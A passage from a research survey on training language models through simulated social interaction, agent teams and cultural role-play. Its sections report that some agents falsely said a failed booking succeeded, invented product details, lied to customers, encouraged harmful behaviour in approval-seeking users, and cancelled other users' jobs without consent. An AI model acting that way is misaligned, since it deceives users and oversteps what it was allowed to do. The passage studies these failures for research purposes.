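Text feedback doesn't correct this, because the characters can't object in their thoughts to details they don't know are invented. The model's context includes the product description when it learns to predict these thoughts, so it may learn that customers don't mind invented details.

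A slight preference is enough to have an effect. Suppose 2% of messages contain an invented detail, and each of 20 independent characters prefers such a message 55% of the time. It then wins the majority vote 67% of the time, if ties are split evenly. With $s$ for the share of such messages and $w$ for their chance of beating an honest one, their share among the winners is

$$s' = s^2 + 2s(1-s)\,w = 0.02^2 + 2 \times 0.02 \times 0.98 \times 0.67 \approx 0.027$$

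One round of selection has raised the share from 2% to 2.7%, although nobody asked for invented details.

Choosing between two messages can at most double the share that contain invented details, even if such a message is chosen whenever there is one. In Qwen's posts, disinformation rose to 2.4 times its original level with rejection fine-tuning, so selection alone probably does not explain the increase. The model may have learned a livelier style in which it also invents more figures.

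### Do more agents correct such faults?

Three studies from 2026 give reasons to doubt that agents would catch these faults by checking one another's work. The studies observed groups of agents but did not train a model on their interactions, so they are only indirect evidence about the quality of training data.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch 95% of cases at an average cost below $1,000 per patient. This was impossible, because catching 95% would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

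In the basic team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers who could not talk to one another. The table shows the percentage-point increase in the share of sepsis cases caught by other arrangements, compared with this team.

| | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +59.5 | +35.7 | +34.8 | +0.9 | +4.7 |
| Team with group chat | +54.2 | +15.9 | −2.8 | +0.3 | +6.3 |
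| Team with safety document | +53.5 | +15.8 | +7.3 | +5.3 | +10.5 |
| Team with safety lead | +78.9 | +23.1 | +37.6 | +15.9 | −0.6 |
| Team with both document and lead | +84.2 | +29.0 | +36.1 | +19.1 | +10.9 |

Group chat helped Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, but not Opus 4.6. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined a document setting out the safety requirements with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any part of it. With Mythos Preview, a team with both caught more cases than the single agent, presumably at a higher cost.

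Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, and when they discovered harm they were less likely to try to fix it. Once the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes, the single agent's average advantage shrank from 24 points to 4. In a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, it shrank only from 12 points to 10, so diffusion of responsibility explains much less of that gap.

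If transcripts from such teams became training data, a model could learn to finish its own part and ignore the result. Simulated critics could have a similar problem if each comments on a draft but none is responsible for the final answer.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, each serving a different user, with a single coordinator that served everyone. In its 77 scenarios, users shared something limited, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The teams usually did worse. When agents serving researchers shared a computing budget and could send messages, teams running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator.

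Agents often participated less in larger teams. As teams sharing the budget grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In group orders and bookings, more than half of the Claude teams made at least one claim about a person that the speaker's information did not support, even without any training to please an audience. However, Claude Opus 5 identified these claims, including those made by its own teams, and nobody checked its judgments against human judgments.

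A team lead helped with the shared budget. But in the group orders, putting a lead in charge of checkout worked no better than retrying, because agents often placed the order before reading a message with an important request. A software rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% for a plain retry.

The agents' values matter too. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 25 GPT-4o agents in a simulated community where residents had to work in shared factories to survive and could share resources or attack one another. They used prompts to strengthen or weaken one value at a time from a standard list of ten in psychology. Without benevolence, the population quickly collapsed. Agents that valued power deceived and betrayed others more often.

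Benevolence was also associated with more sycophancy, or telling others what they want to hear (correlation 0.79). Benevolent simulated critics could therefore give feedback that is too generous. Zhang and colleagues caution that they changed values only through prompts and that scarcity made cooperation unusually important. The correlations also depend on GPT-5's classifications of the behaviour.

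### Is the criterion to blame?

Defenders of simulated scenes can reply that these failures come from asking the wrong question. A different question would expose many of them, but often only if the judge also had more information. El and Zou's customers chose what they would buy, and nobody asked them whether the pitch was honest. The modulator in MATRIX, by contrast, looks for harm, and Stable Alignment tells its raters to value honesty.

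| Fault | Question that could expose it | What the judge would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Invented silicone case | Is it true? | The product description |
| Wrong death toll | Is it true? | The news article |
| Populist attack on opponents | Is it fair to the people it describes? | The speech, and a standard of fairness |
| Encouragement of a dangerous act | Who could get hurt? | The post |
| Missed sepsis cases | Who could get hurt? | Test results for the whole program |
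| Unsupported claim about a user | Is it true? | What the agent had been told |
| Cancelling another user's job | Did the owner agree? | The messages between the agents |

An honesty judge without the product description would probably have passed the silicone case. Hindsight, as in *RLHS*, would help the customer who opens the parcel, but a reader may never learn that the death toll in a post was wrong. GPT-4o did find such faults when it had the source, so El and Zou could have used it to remove faulty messages before training. They suggest something similar, but warn that fixed checks cannot cover every kind of misbehaviour.

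Changing the criterion can also involve a conflict between goals. In *Worse Together*, GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or reduced other users' jobs without consent. Runs where they did this usually scored higher on the total value of completed work, so a judge of the group's success would have rewarded the behavior.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) supports this reply. It tests customer-service agents that have a business reason to deny customers something they are owed, using a preliminary question to confirm that the agent knows what the customer is entitled to. Fine-tuning on answers selected for honesty significantly reduced lying. Training that favoured the company did not significantly increase lying, so a self-interested reward does not always make a model less honest, at least in small training runs.

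In the same benchmark, the simulated customers could always look up the policy and their own records, but those who trusted the agent were less likely to do so. Customers with low initial trust detected 72% of the lies told by the eleven models that lied most readily, while those with high initial trust detected 32%. A trusting audience would therefore reward many lies that it could have checked.

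Even a judge that is asked the right question and given enough information misses some bad responses, and training can favour the ones it misses. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on approval from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. In simulated therapy conversations, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who wanted approval for it, even when they made up only 2% of users. It gave the other users appropriate advice.

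Williams and colleagues then had a language model remove problematic conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the trained model learned subtler forms of manipulation. Adding ordinary safety data reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, but improved the model's scores on safety tests.

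## Can a model learn a particular community's norms from simulated interaction?

Developers may want a model to fit in with one community, such as a country, a workplace or a group of friends. The model has probably read about some of that community's norms. For example, it may already know that younger people in China often defer to older ones, so training only has to make it act on this knowledge. Other norms are too local or too new to appear in its training data. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a care home where new staff have to work out where to walk, when they may change the television channel and how residents line up for snacks. A model that is good at using norms it recalls can still be bad at learning new ones.

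### Role-playing five national cultures

Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, try to bring out national norms through role-play. Their method, CLCA, has five steps:

1. *Scenes.* GPT-4 adapts social tasks from SOTOPIA-π to Britain, China, Germany, Japan or Mexico. A bar in London becomes a teahouse in Suzhou, and Anthony becomes Henrik or Kenji. Further scenes come from existing collections of social norms.
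2. *Conversations.* Llama 3.1 70B plays both characters, each with a private goal. The prompt sums up the culture in a few phrases. China, for instance, is "highly hierarchical", "moderately collective" and "highly restrained".
3. *Filtering.* GPT-4 rates the quality of each conversation and its fit with the culture, then reviews these ratings. Out of about 2,100 conversations, 509 remained.
4. *Intents.* A model states what each speaker is trying to achieve with each remark, and adds a cultural expectation if it sees one.
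5. *Training.* Through SFT, a smaller model learns to write both characters' lines and to state the intents.

In one printed conversation, a 35-year-old security guard in a Chinese shopping mall tells a 45-year-old tourist where the toilet is, then offers to escort him there. The stated intent is to show the respect that Chinese culture expects for older people. Liu and colleagues warn that their data may contain stereotypes and caricatures, and this conversation could well be an example.

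To test the result, they used 44 questions about social values and norms from the World Values Survey, which polls representative samples of people in many countries. The model answered as 1,000 personas per country, each with the age, job, education and other details of a real respondent. Let $P_i(k)$ be the share of personas that gave answer $k$ to question $i$, and $Q_i(k)$ the share of real respondents who did. The distance between them, averaged over $M$ questions, is

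$$D = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{k} P_i(k)\,\log\frac{P_i(k)}{Q_i(k)}$$

The distance is zero if the personas' answer shares match those of real people, and it grows if the personas favour unpopular answers or vary too little. Training reduced it from 0.60 to 0.51 for Llama 3.1 8B. Assuming natural logarithms, a model that gave only one answer to each question would score 0.60 if 55% of real people chose that answer, and 0.51 if 60% did.

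The table shows how much closer each model came to the survey. Negative numbers mean that it moved away.

| Starting model | China | Germany | Britain | Mexico | Japan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.050 | 0.178 | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.070 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.084 | 0.017 | −0.006 | 0.014 | 0.012 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.004 | −0.010 | 0.028 | 0.015 |
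| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.023 | 0.001 | −0.022 | 0.012 | 0.001 | −0.006 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.070 | 0.117 | −0.037 | 0.058 | 0.010 | 0.043 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.014 | 0.076 | 0.058 | 0.043 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.007 | −0.001 | 0.012 | 0.005 |

Most of the changes are improvements, but many are tiny. Qwen2.5 7B got slightly worse, though it began at 0.48, which was closer to the survey than any other model came even after training. Liu and colleagues wanted to counter the Western bias of language models, but the largest average gain was for Germany.

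### What produced the gains?

Liu and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B on other data to see which parts of the method mattered. Accuracy here is the share of questions on which a persona gave the same answer as the real respondent it was based on.

| Training data | Accuracy | Distance from survey |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 0.601 |
| Conversations and intents (CLCA) | 39.7% | 0.511 |
| Conversations only | 34.5% | 0.570 |
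| Intents only | 31.2% | 0.604 |
| CLCA without filtering | 36.1% | 0.564 |
| CLCA with Qwen2.5 32B playing the roles | 34.9% | 0.562 |
| Conversations about mathematics | 32.6% | 0.582 |
| Conversations about facts from Wikipedia | 32.4% | 0.601 |
| Role-played talk about food, festivals and the like | 31.5% | 0.613 |

Training on conversations alone reduced the distance by 0.031, but training on conversations about mathematics reduced it by 0.019, so much of that gain may have little to do with culture. The large improvement came only when the model also learned the intents. Liu and colleagues take this as support for theories of cultural learning, which hold that people imitate others and also understand why they act as they do.

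The controls with cultural facts show that knowing about dishes such as Kung Pao chicken doesn't help a model predict social attitudes. But food and festivals have little to do with the survey's questions, so these controls don't show that interaction is necessary. A better control would state a country's typical attitudes directly, without conversation.

The role-play prompts did contain such statements. Some of the phrases came from the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which uses World Values Survey answers to place countries on two scales, from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. The larger model therefore had a rough summary of earlier survey results when it wrote the conversations, and the smaller model then took a test based on the same survey.

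A small check with people from each country suggests that survey scores and authenticity can diverge. Germany had the largest gain in survey scores, but German annotators found 61% of the intents that mentioned German culture plausible, while the figure for Japan was 92%. The check covered five conversations per country, and some annotators gave opposite verdicts on the same material.

### Negotiating between cultures

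Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, took values directly from people's survey answers rather than from a model's idea of what people value. They turned the answers into about 150,000 open-ended questions and answers and fine-tuned eight agents on them, one each for China, Denmark, Iraq, Mexico, Russia, Spain, Thailand and the United States. If 30% of a country's respondents chose an option, about 30% of the examples for that question expressed it, so minority opinions stayed in the data.

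Two agents then negotiate over a contentious question. Each begins with a few guidelines and a weight for each one. A program looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of weights from which neither side can gain by changing its own weights alone. Each agent then proposes a new guideline, and the process repeats until no proposal raises either side's utility:

$$U = 5 \cdot \text{consistency} + 5 \cdot \text{acceptance} + 2 \cdot \text{novelty}$$

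Consistency measures how similar a guideline is to the agent's original position, acceptance measures how similar it is to the other side's guidelines, and novelty measures how different it is from the agent's earlier proposals.

Zhang and colleagues compared negotiation with ordinary debate and with "consultancy", in which each agent revises its answer after an instruction to consider the other culture. By their measure, the two sides moved closer on 84% of topics with negotiation, 41% with debate and 39% with consultancy. In debates between the American and Thai agents, the outcome drifted towards the American position. Any method that lets agents talk until they agree may therefore favour the position most common in the underlying model's training data.

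The 84% is less impressive than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues measured how surprising each agent found the other's text and counted a success whenever the difference between the two scores shrank. If the scores rose from 30 and 20 to 40 and 38, the difference would fall from 10 to 2, which would count as a success even though both agents found the other's text more surprising than before.

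Training the agents on the negotiated answers with DPO brought them closer together on the cultural map, but both moved towards traditional values. Compromise alone would have left them between their starting points, so something else must have contributed to the shift. The training moves each agent away from the community it was built to represent, which is useful for mediation but not for learning that community's norms.

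### Recognising a group's habits

A model may already have learned the norms that a group chat follows, but it still has to identify which ones apply. For example, some groups of friends respond to bad news with sympathy, and others with a practical suggestion.

*LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) gave eight models transcripts of such chats and had them write the next message. It kept only scenarios in which a typical assistant's reply would break the group's norm. On average, the models followed the norm in 33% of the scenarios. Adding a hint to the prompt that a repeated pattern or norm might be relevant raised the average to 46%. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 37% to 84% and Claude Fable 5 from 47% to 82%, but GPT-5.5 hardly changed. At least two models could therefore identify the norm but usually didn't without the hint. The test has only 38 scenarios, and a Gemini model judged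 the replies.

*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) let the chat continue after a mistake so that simulated members could react. Claude Opus 4.7 backed down after 84% of reprimands, compared with 58% to 72% for four open models. An apology was enough to count as backing down, so this doesn't prove that a model understood its mistake. The models' existing habits also made some norms harder to follow. Across all six models, compliance was 99% when the group used first names or other informal address, but 64% when it expected formal address.

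### A café with an invented rule

Li and colleagues wanted norms that no model could know beforehand. NormGym is a grid world with ten layouts, such as a café, a bank and a library. A newcomer, played by the model under test, shares the space with other agents who wear orange, green or blue shirts to mark their social group. One of 50 arbitrary norms applies to everyone:

- *Access* (12 norms) restricts where agents may go, for instance which seats they may use.
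- *Procedure* (11 norms) restricts how or when they move, for instance only on even-numbered turns.
- *Coordination* (16 norms) fixes the shape of the queue at a counter, such as a zigzag or a staircase.
- *Allocation* (11 norms) governs shared resources, for instance by giving each social group its own door.

Breaking a norm is always physically possible. The offender gets a red cross that everyone can see for one step.

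In one example, the norm is that nobody may leave through the bottom door. The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café, where it has to reach a given place and then leave by any door. The system replaces agents as they finish, including the newcomer, whose memory carries over. Most of the others know the norm and use the left or right door. One doesn't know it, so occasionally an agent leaves through the bottom door and gets a red cross. After every step, the newcomer writes down its best guess at the norm and how confident it is.

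Its last guess then stays fixed for six test episodes, three in the café and three in a layout it has not seen. In the tests, the norm is an obstacle to the newcomer's goals. Here the newcomer has to sit at the bottom right, where the nearest exit is the forbidden bottom door. Each goal earns 10 points, each step loses 0.1 and a violation deducts 20. If the task takes 20 steps through the bottom door and 30 through the right one, the short route scores $20 - 2 - 20 = -2$ and the long one $20 - 3 = 17$. An episode counts as a joint success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without a violation.

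GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, passed every test of this norm. Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment but gave all the other agents a harmless habit of pausing after every move. The model inferred rules about queueing and right of way from the pauses, and missed the rule about the door.

### How well models acquired the norms

| Joint success (%) | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All, same layout | All, new layout |
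|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Best human participant per norm | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

The first four columns are for the same layout, on which four small open models reached at most 3.3%. Stronger models have appeared since, so the exact scores may soon be out of date. The comparison between the two GPT-5.6 Sol rows is more informative, because it shows that the model could usually follow a norm once it knew it. Its main difficulty was finding out what the norm was. The prompts told it to infer the group's norm, so the reason can't be that it didn't look for one.

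The human figure shows that people can solve most of the tasks, but it doesn't measure how well an average person does. Fifty participants each tried two of the 25 norms, so about four people attempted each norm, and only the best result for each norm counted. If a typical person had an even chance of success, at least one of four people would succeed 94% of the time.

### Learning from other people's mistakes

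The models' guesses improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then levelled off, even though violations continued. Guesses improved most after a model's own violations, less after others' violations, and hardly at all after it watched others behave correctly. Human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or on both kinds of evidence.

In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to stay more than six cells away from members of other groups. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without a penalty. Any one of these moves should have cast doubt on the rule, but the model revised its belief only after it received a penalty itself.

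The way Li and colleagues presented the evidence may explain part of this. Their prompts included a written record of the last ten steps, plus up to five earlier steps that had earned the newcomer a penalty. The record marked the newcomer's penalties but not those of other agents, which appeared only as crosses in the current image. The model lost this information one step later unless it had mentioned the penalty in its reasoning. It also never saw all 173 moves at once. A fairer test would record everyone's penalties in the same way.

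Models also tended to infer rules that didn't exist. Of the rules in Claude Opus 5's final guesses, 43% had no basis in the actual norm. In one case, the model described the queue correctly but added a prescribed exit route and areas to avoid.

Similar problems appear in a setting without any spatial reasoning. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a newcomer joins a group of agents discussing exam questions. The group follows an invented norm, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because", and answers "No response." to anyone who doesn't. Even a Claude Sonnet model could not learn such norms from a memory of earlier discussions alone. Adding a component that looks for norms and edits the newcomer's messages helped, but unevenly. When group members also had meaningless habits, the newcomer copied these along with the norm, even when Wynn and colleagues penalised it for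 doing so. GPT-5.6 Sol did better in NormGym, where it kept a perfect score on six of eight norms when such habits were added.

### Can training teach this skill?

Li and colleagues fine-tuned the small open model Qwen3-VL 4B on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. They did a separate training run for each family of norms and compared four objectives, using a method similar to GRPO.

| Training objective | Score on the trained task, before → after | Joint success on new norms |
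|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.0% |
| Pick the norm from a list | 16.6% → 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choose a permitted, efficient action | 26.0% → 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 53.4% → 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Choose actions and judge moves | 39.7% → 70.2% | 13.7% |

The model improved a lot at each exercise, but this barely carried over to full episodes. The best result was seven successes in 51 episodes (13.7%). The version trained only to judge other agents' moves had no successes, although this should have been good practice in learning from them. The comparison is not quite fair, because only the other three versions started with SFT on successful episodes by other models. In all four versions, the model's guesses about the norm hardly changed after it observed other agents.

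These experiments used one small model, so a larger one might learn more. But unlike CLCA, they directly tested whether practice with some norms helps a model learn others.

### From invented rules to real communities

CLCA's survey gains do not show that a model can learn norms from social evidence, because nobody from the community reacts to what the small model does. The small model learns from conversations written by a larger model that had already learned about China or Mexico. If attitudes in Mexico changed tomorrow, the same procedure would still produce much the same conversations.

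Simulated scenes could probably teach a model an arbitrary rule. After training on enough conversations in which everyone avoids a particular door, the model would presumably avoid it too. But whoever writes those conversations must already know the rule. If the simulating model knows nothing about a community, knowledge of its norms has to come from its members, or from a model that can learn by watching them.

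NormGym is a limited guide to how well models would learn norms among real people. Its grid world is easier than real life in some ways, because the other agents follow a script, the norms never change, and every violation brings an immediate and visible penalty. Real disapproval may be only a silence or a missing invitation, and people disagree about what is acceptable. The grid world is also harder in some ways, since a newcomer to a care home can ask a colleague, and most real norms have some purpose that helps people guess them.

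Liu and colleagues chose their five countries partly because enough survey answers were available to check the results. For cultures with less data, they suggest collecting more from real people.

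## Do the simulated judges only repeat the values the model already had?

A simulation's lessons about a community's norms are limited by what the model behind the characters has already learned, and so are its moral judgments. If one model plays the user, the neighbour, the police officer and the critic, every reaction in the scene comes from that model and its prompts. Even if ten characters object to an answer, their objections add no evidence about what people value beyond what the model already contained.

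### The objection as a claim about evidence

Let $H$ be what the people in some community value, $M$ the model, $P$ the prompts and $S$ the text of the scene. A computer generates $S$ from $M$, $P$ and random numbers that have nothing to do with the community. A basic result in information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

$$I(H; S) \leq I(H; M, P)$$

where $I$ measures how much one can learn about one thing from another. The scene can't reveal more about the community than the model and the prompts do together. Running a thousand scenes instead of one doesn't change this.

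Prompts can add values, as the list of criteria in the Sandbox rating prompt does, but these are the values of whoever wrote them. The simulation can go beyond what the model and prompts already contain only if it receives something from outside, such as survey answers, a real user's reaction or a model trained on other text. In Stable Alignment, OpenAI's models play the agents and observers, so the small LLaMA model can learn values it did not have before. But it still can't learn more about people than OpenAI's models and the prompts contain.

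The developers of these methods largely accept the point. Pang and colleagues say only that role-play activates norms from pretraining that would otherwise stay "fragmented and underutilized". Liu and colleagues warn that Stable Alignment's simulations may mostly reflect mainstream judgments. They suggest that some groups can be represented accurately only by models trained on data from their communities, and that agents may need web access to keep up with changing norms. Both suggestions bring in information from outside the simulation.

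### Knowing a norm without applying it

Even if the simulated judges only repeat values the model already had, they may still be useful, because a model can know a norm and fail to act on it. People who know the axioms of mathematics still learn from a proof, although everything in it follows from those axioms. Similarly, including the neighbour in a scene about breaking into their wifi could make a model apply norms it already knows.

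Experiments with MATRIX support the idea that a model can improve without a new source of values. When the uncensored 30-billion-parameter model answered with and without a simulation, GPT-4 preferred the answer written after the simulation in 81% to 91% of comparisons on the four datasets, and the other answer in only 3% to 7%. The same model wrote both answers, so the improvement needed no outside values. Similarly, in *OOD-MMSafe*, a written policy led GPT-5.1 to identify many dangers that it had otherwise missed.

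The reply does not refute the objection, because a simulation can improve a model's conduct without adding evidence about human values. Better conduct is enough for a question about robbing a bank. But if people disagree, or the model is wrong about what they think, simulation may only make the model apply its mistaken view more consistently.

A few observations would help to tell whether a simulation only activates existing values or adds new ones.

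| Observation | If it only activates values | If it adds values |
|---|---|---|
| Before any scene, someone asks the model whether its draft is acceptable | It usually says no | It often says yes |
| The scene concerns a group whose views the model predicts badly | Its judgments get no closer to the group's | They get closer |
| A different model plays the same cast | The verdicts change with the model | The verdicts stay much the same |
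| The community has a norm that is newer than the model | The scene does not reveal the norm | The scene reveals it |

The question about the draft is the easiest test to run, but it is not decisive. A scene can bring together facts and principles that the model had not previously combined, and lead it to a verdict it would not have given before, even though it has learned nothing more about people. Neither the MATRIX nor the Stable Alignment experiments included this test. There is more evidence about groups whose views a model predicts badly, because surveys record what real people think.

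### Ten thousand simulated survey answers

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) tests whether models that play people from different countries disagree as much as those people do. The data come from the World Values Survey, which was also used to test CLCA, and cover Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

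A persona of about 60 words described each real respondent's age, sex, country, religion, trust in others, community involvement and position on the two scales of the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map. One persona is a 68-year-old Roman Catholic man from Australia with strongly traditional views, who generally trusts other people. The model received a persona and a survey question and had to reply with the number this person would choose. The test used 10,000 such pairs, covering six questions on subjects such as the importance of family, confidence in the government, and whether homosexuality is justifiable.

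Besides accuracy, Ziaei measured how much of the real variety the simulated answers kept:

$$\sigma_r = \frac{\sigma_{\text{pred}}}{\sigma_{\text{truth}}}$$

For each question in each country, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the real answers, then averaged this ratio over all countries and questions. A value of 1 means the simulated people differ as much as the real ones, and 0 means the simulated people all give the same answer.

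The most informative comparison follows one model, Llama 3.1 70B, through the stages of Tulu 3, an openly documented post-training programme.

| Stage of training | Spread, all countries | Five Western countries | Seven other countries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| After SFT | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 51.2% |
| After DPO | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 49.7% |
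| After reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 50.6% |
| DPO version, fine-tuned on survey answers | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 57.9% |

SFT halved the spread and raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. It also created the gap between Western and other countries, and later stages did not close it. The training examples were for a general assistant, so they were not intended to change how the model plays Nigerians or Germans.

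The pretrained model's answers varied more than real people's, and some of that variation must be noise. The model also received its prompts in a different format. However, the overall distribution of its answers was closer to the human distribution than that of any other model in the study. Among commercial models, GPT-4o's answers had 58% of the human spread, Claude Opus 4's had 60% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's had 87%.

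Someone who ignored the personas and always gave the most common answer to each question would be right 52.6% of the time. Of the eleven models without survey training, only GPT-4o did better, at 52.8%.

### Nigeria in one answer

Fine-tuning on survey answers raised accuracy but made the simulated people more alike. The most accurate model kept 70% to 87% of the spread in answers in the Western countries, but only 25% in Kenya, 16% in Ethiopia and 11% in Nigeria. A developer who used this model to simulate twenty Nigerians would get nearly the same answer from all of them.

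Some loss of spread is unavoidable if a model always gives its best guess. If $X$ is the persona and $Y$ the answer, the variance of real answers has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big]$$

The first part is the difference between the average answers of people with different personas. The second is disagreement among people with the same persona, which is lost if a model gives the average answer for each persona. From 462,000 survey records, Ziaei estimated that such a model would have a $\sigma_r$ of only about 0.31, even if every average were correct. A value below 1 therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores its personas. But the fine-tuned model's figures for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya were below the estimates for such a model in those countries (0.31, 0.38 and 0.33), so it failed to reproduce differences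 that the personas described.

A model could restore the second part by sampling answers in proportion to how common each one is among similar people. In most of the tests the model could not do this, because it always gave its most probable answer. Ziaei therefore raised the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, from 0 to 1, at which a model samples from its unaltered probabilities. Only 3.7% of the most accurate model's answers changed, and its $\sigma_r$ rose from 0.50 to 0.51. In a smaller fine-tuned model, Qwen 3.5 9B, $\sigma_r$ rose from 0.62 to 0.65. Both models had evidently put most of their probability on one answer per persona. Ziaei tested only these two models, both fine-tuned with survey data, so models that had only general post-training may contain more variety than their top answers show.

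In one experiment, rewarding Qwen 3.5 9B for common answers worsened its $\sigma_r$ from 0.73 to 0.21. The reward was proportional to an answer's popularity among real respondents. If 60% of people choose one answer and 40% another, the rewards are 1 and 0.67, so the best strategy is to always give the majority's answer.

One of the six questions asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The most accurate model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents and was right 79% of the time. Real answers varied a good deal, and the average in Kenya was 3.44. A simulated panel of Kenyans would therefore show a consensus that does not exist, although most developers would be glad to have a model that rejects domestic violence whatever role it plays. GPT-4o also answered 1 every time when it played respondents one at a time. When Ziaei asked it to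 estimate the distribution of answers instead, it produced about the right spread, so it had information about people's disagreement that it did not use in the role-play.

Six questions with English prompts are limited evidence, but other studies found similar results. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026), personas often gave similar answers about visual preferences even where the human groups strongly disagreed. Much longer descriptions of the same personas hardly helped. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that personas based on people's values gave more varied answers than prompts that named only a country, but their answers were still much less varied than those of real people.

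### Whom demographic personas help

A simulated judge has to rate a text, which is somewhat different from answering a survey. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open models rate how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite workplace emails were and how intimate tweets were, each on a five-point scale. They compared these ratings with about 43,000 from 971 people whose gender, age, race and education were known.

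Without a persona, the models gave ratings closest to those of White and college-educated people, so a simulated judge with no assigned identity is not neutral.

Giving the judge a demographic profile helped models that had only been pretrained, for every group. In instruction-tuned models, the average effect was close to zero, with gains for some groups and losses for others. The table shows how much the similarity to a group's real ratings changed when the model received that group's profile. Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and a change of 0.025 corresponds to moving a tenth of the model's probability by one step on the rating scale.

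| Profile given to instruction-tuned models | Change on offensive comments |
|---|---|
| Black | −0.074 |
| Asian | −0.035 |
| Woman | −0.035 |
| Black woman | −0.087 |

Asking a model to rate a comment as if it were a Black woman would therefore make its ratings less like Black women's ratings than if the prompt had specified no identity. The losses were much smaller for intimacy ratings, and no minority profile did worse on politeness ratings.

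The profiles seem to activate a stereotype that certain groups take offence more easily. Black participants rated comments 0.052 more offensive than average on a scale from 0 to 1, but the profile for Black people raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were practically average, yet the profile for women raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Larger models matched people's ratings better overall but were no better at using the profiles.

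All the texts were in English, and each had only about six ratings, so there were few ratings from any one group. On average, instruction-tuned models still matched people's ratings better than pretrained models did, even when the pretrained models were given a profile. But after instruction tuning, profiles no longer improved the match for every group, and in Ziaei's study the simulated people became more alike. This is a problem for simulated scenes, which need models that reliably follow instructions to play a role.

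### Why a hundred judges can count as two

One could hope that a large number of judges makes up for the weaknesses of each. This works if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of $n$ judges has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1 + (n-1)\rho\big]$$

Independent judges would have an average error with variance $\sigma^2/n$. The correlated panel is therefore only as precise as a smaller number of independent judges:

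$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With an illustrative correlation of 0.6, a hundred judges count as

$$\frac{100}{1 + 99 \times 0.6} \approx 1.7$$

The number can never exceed $1/\rho$, however many judges join the panel.

| Correlation of errors | 3 judges | 10 judges | 100 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
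| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

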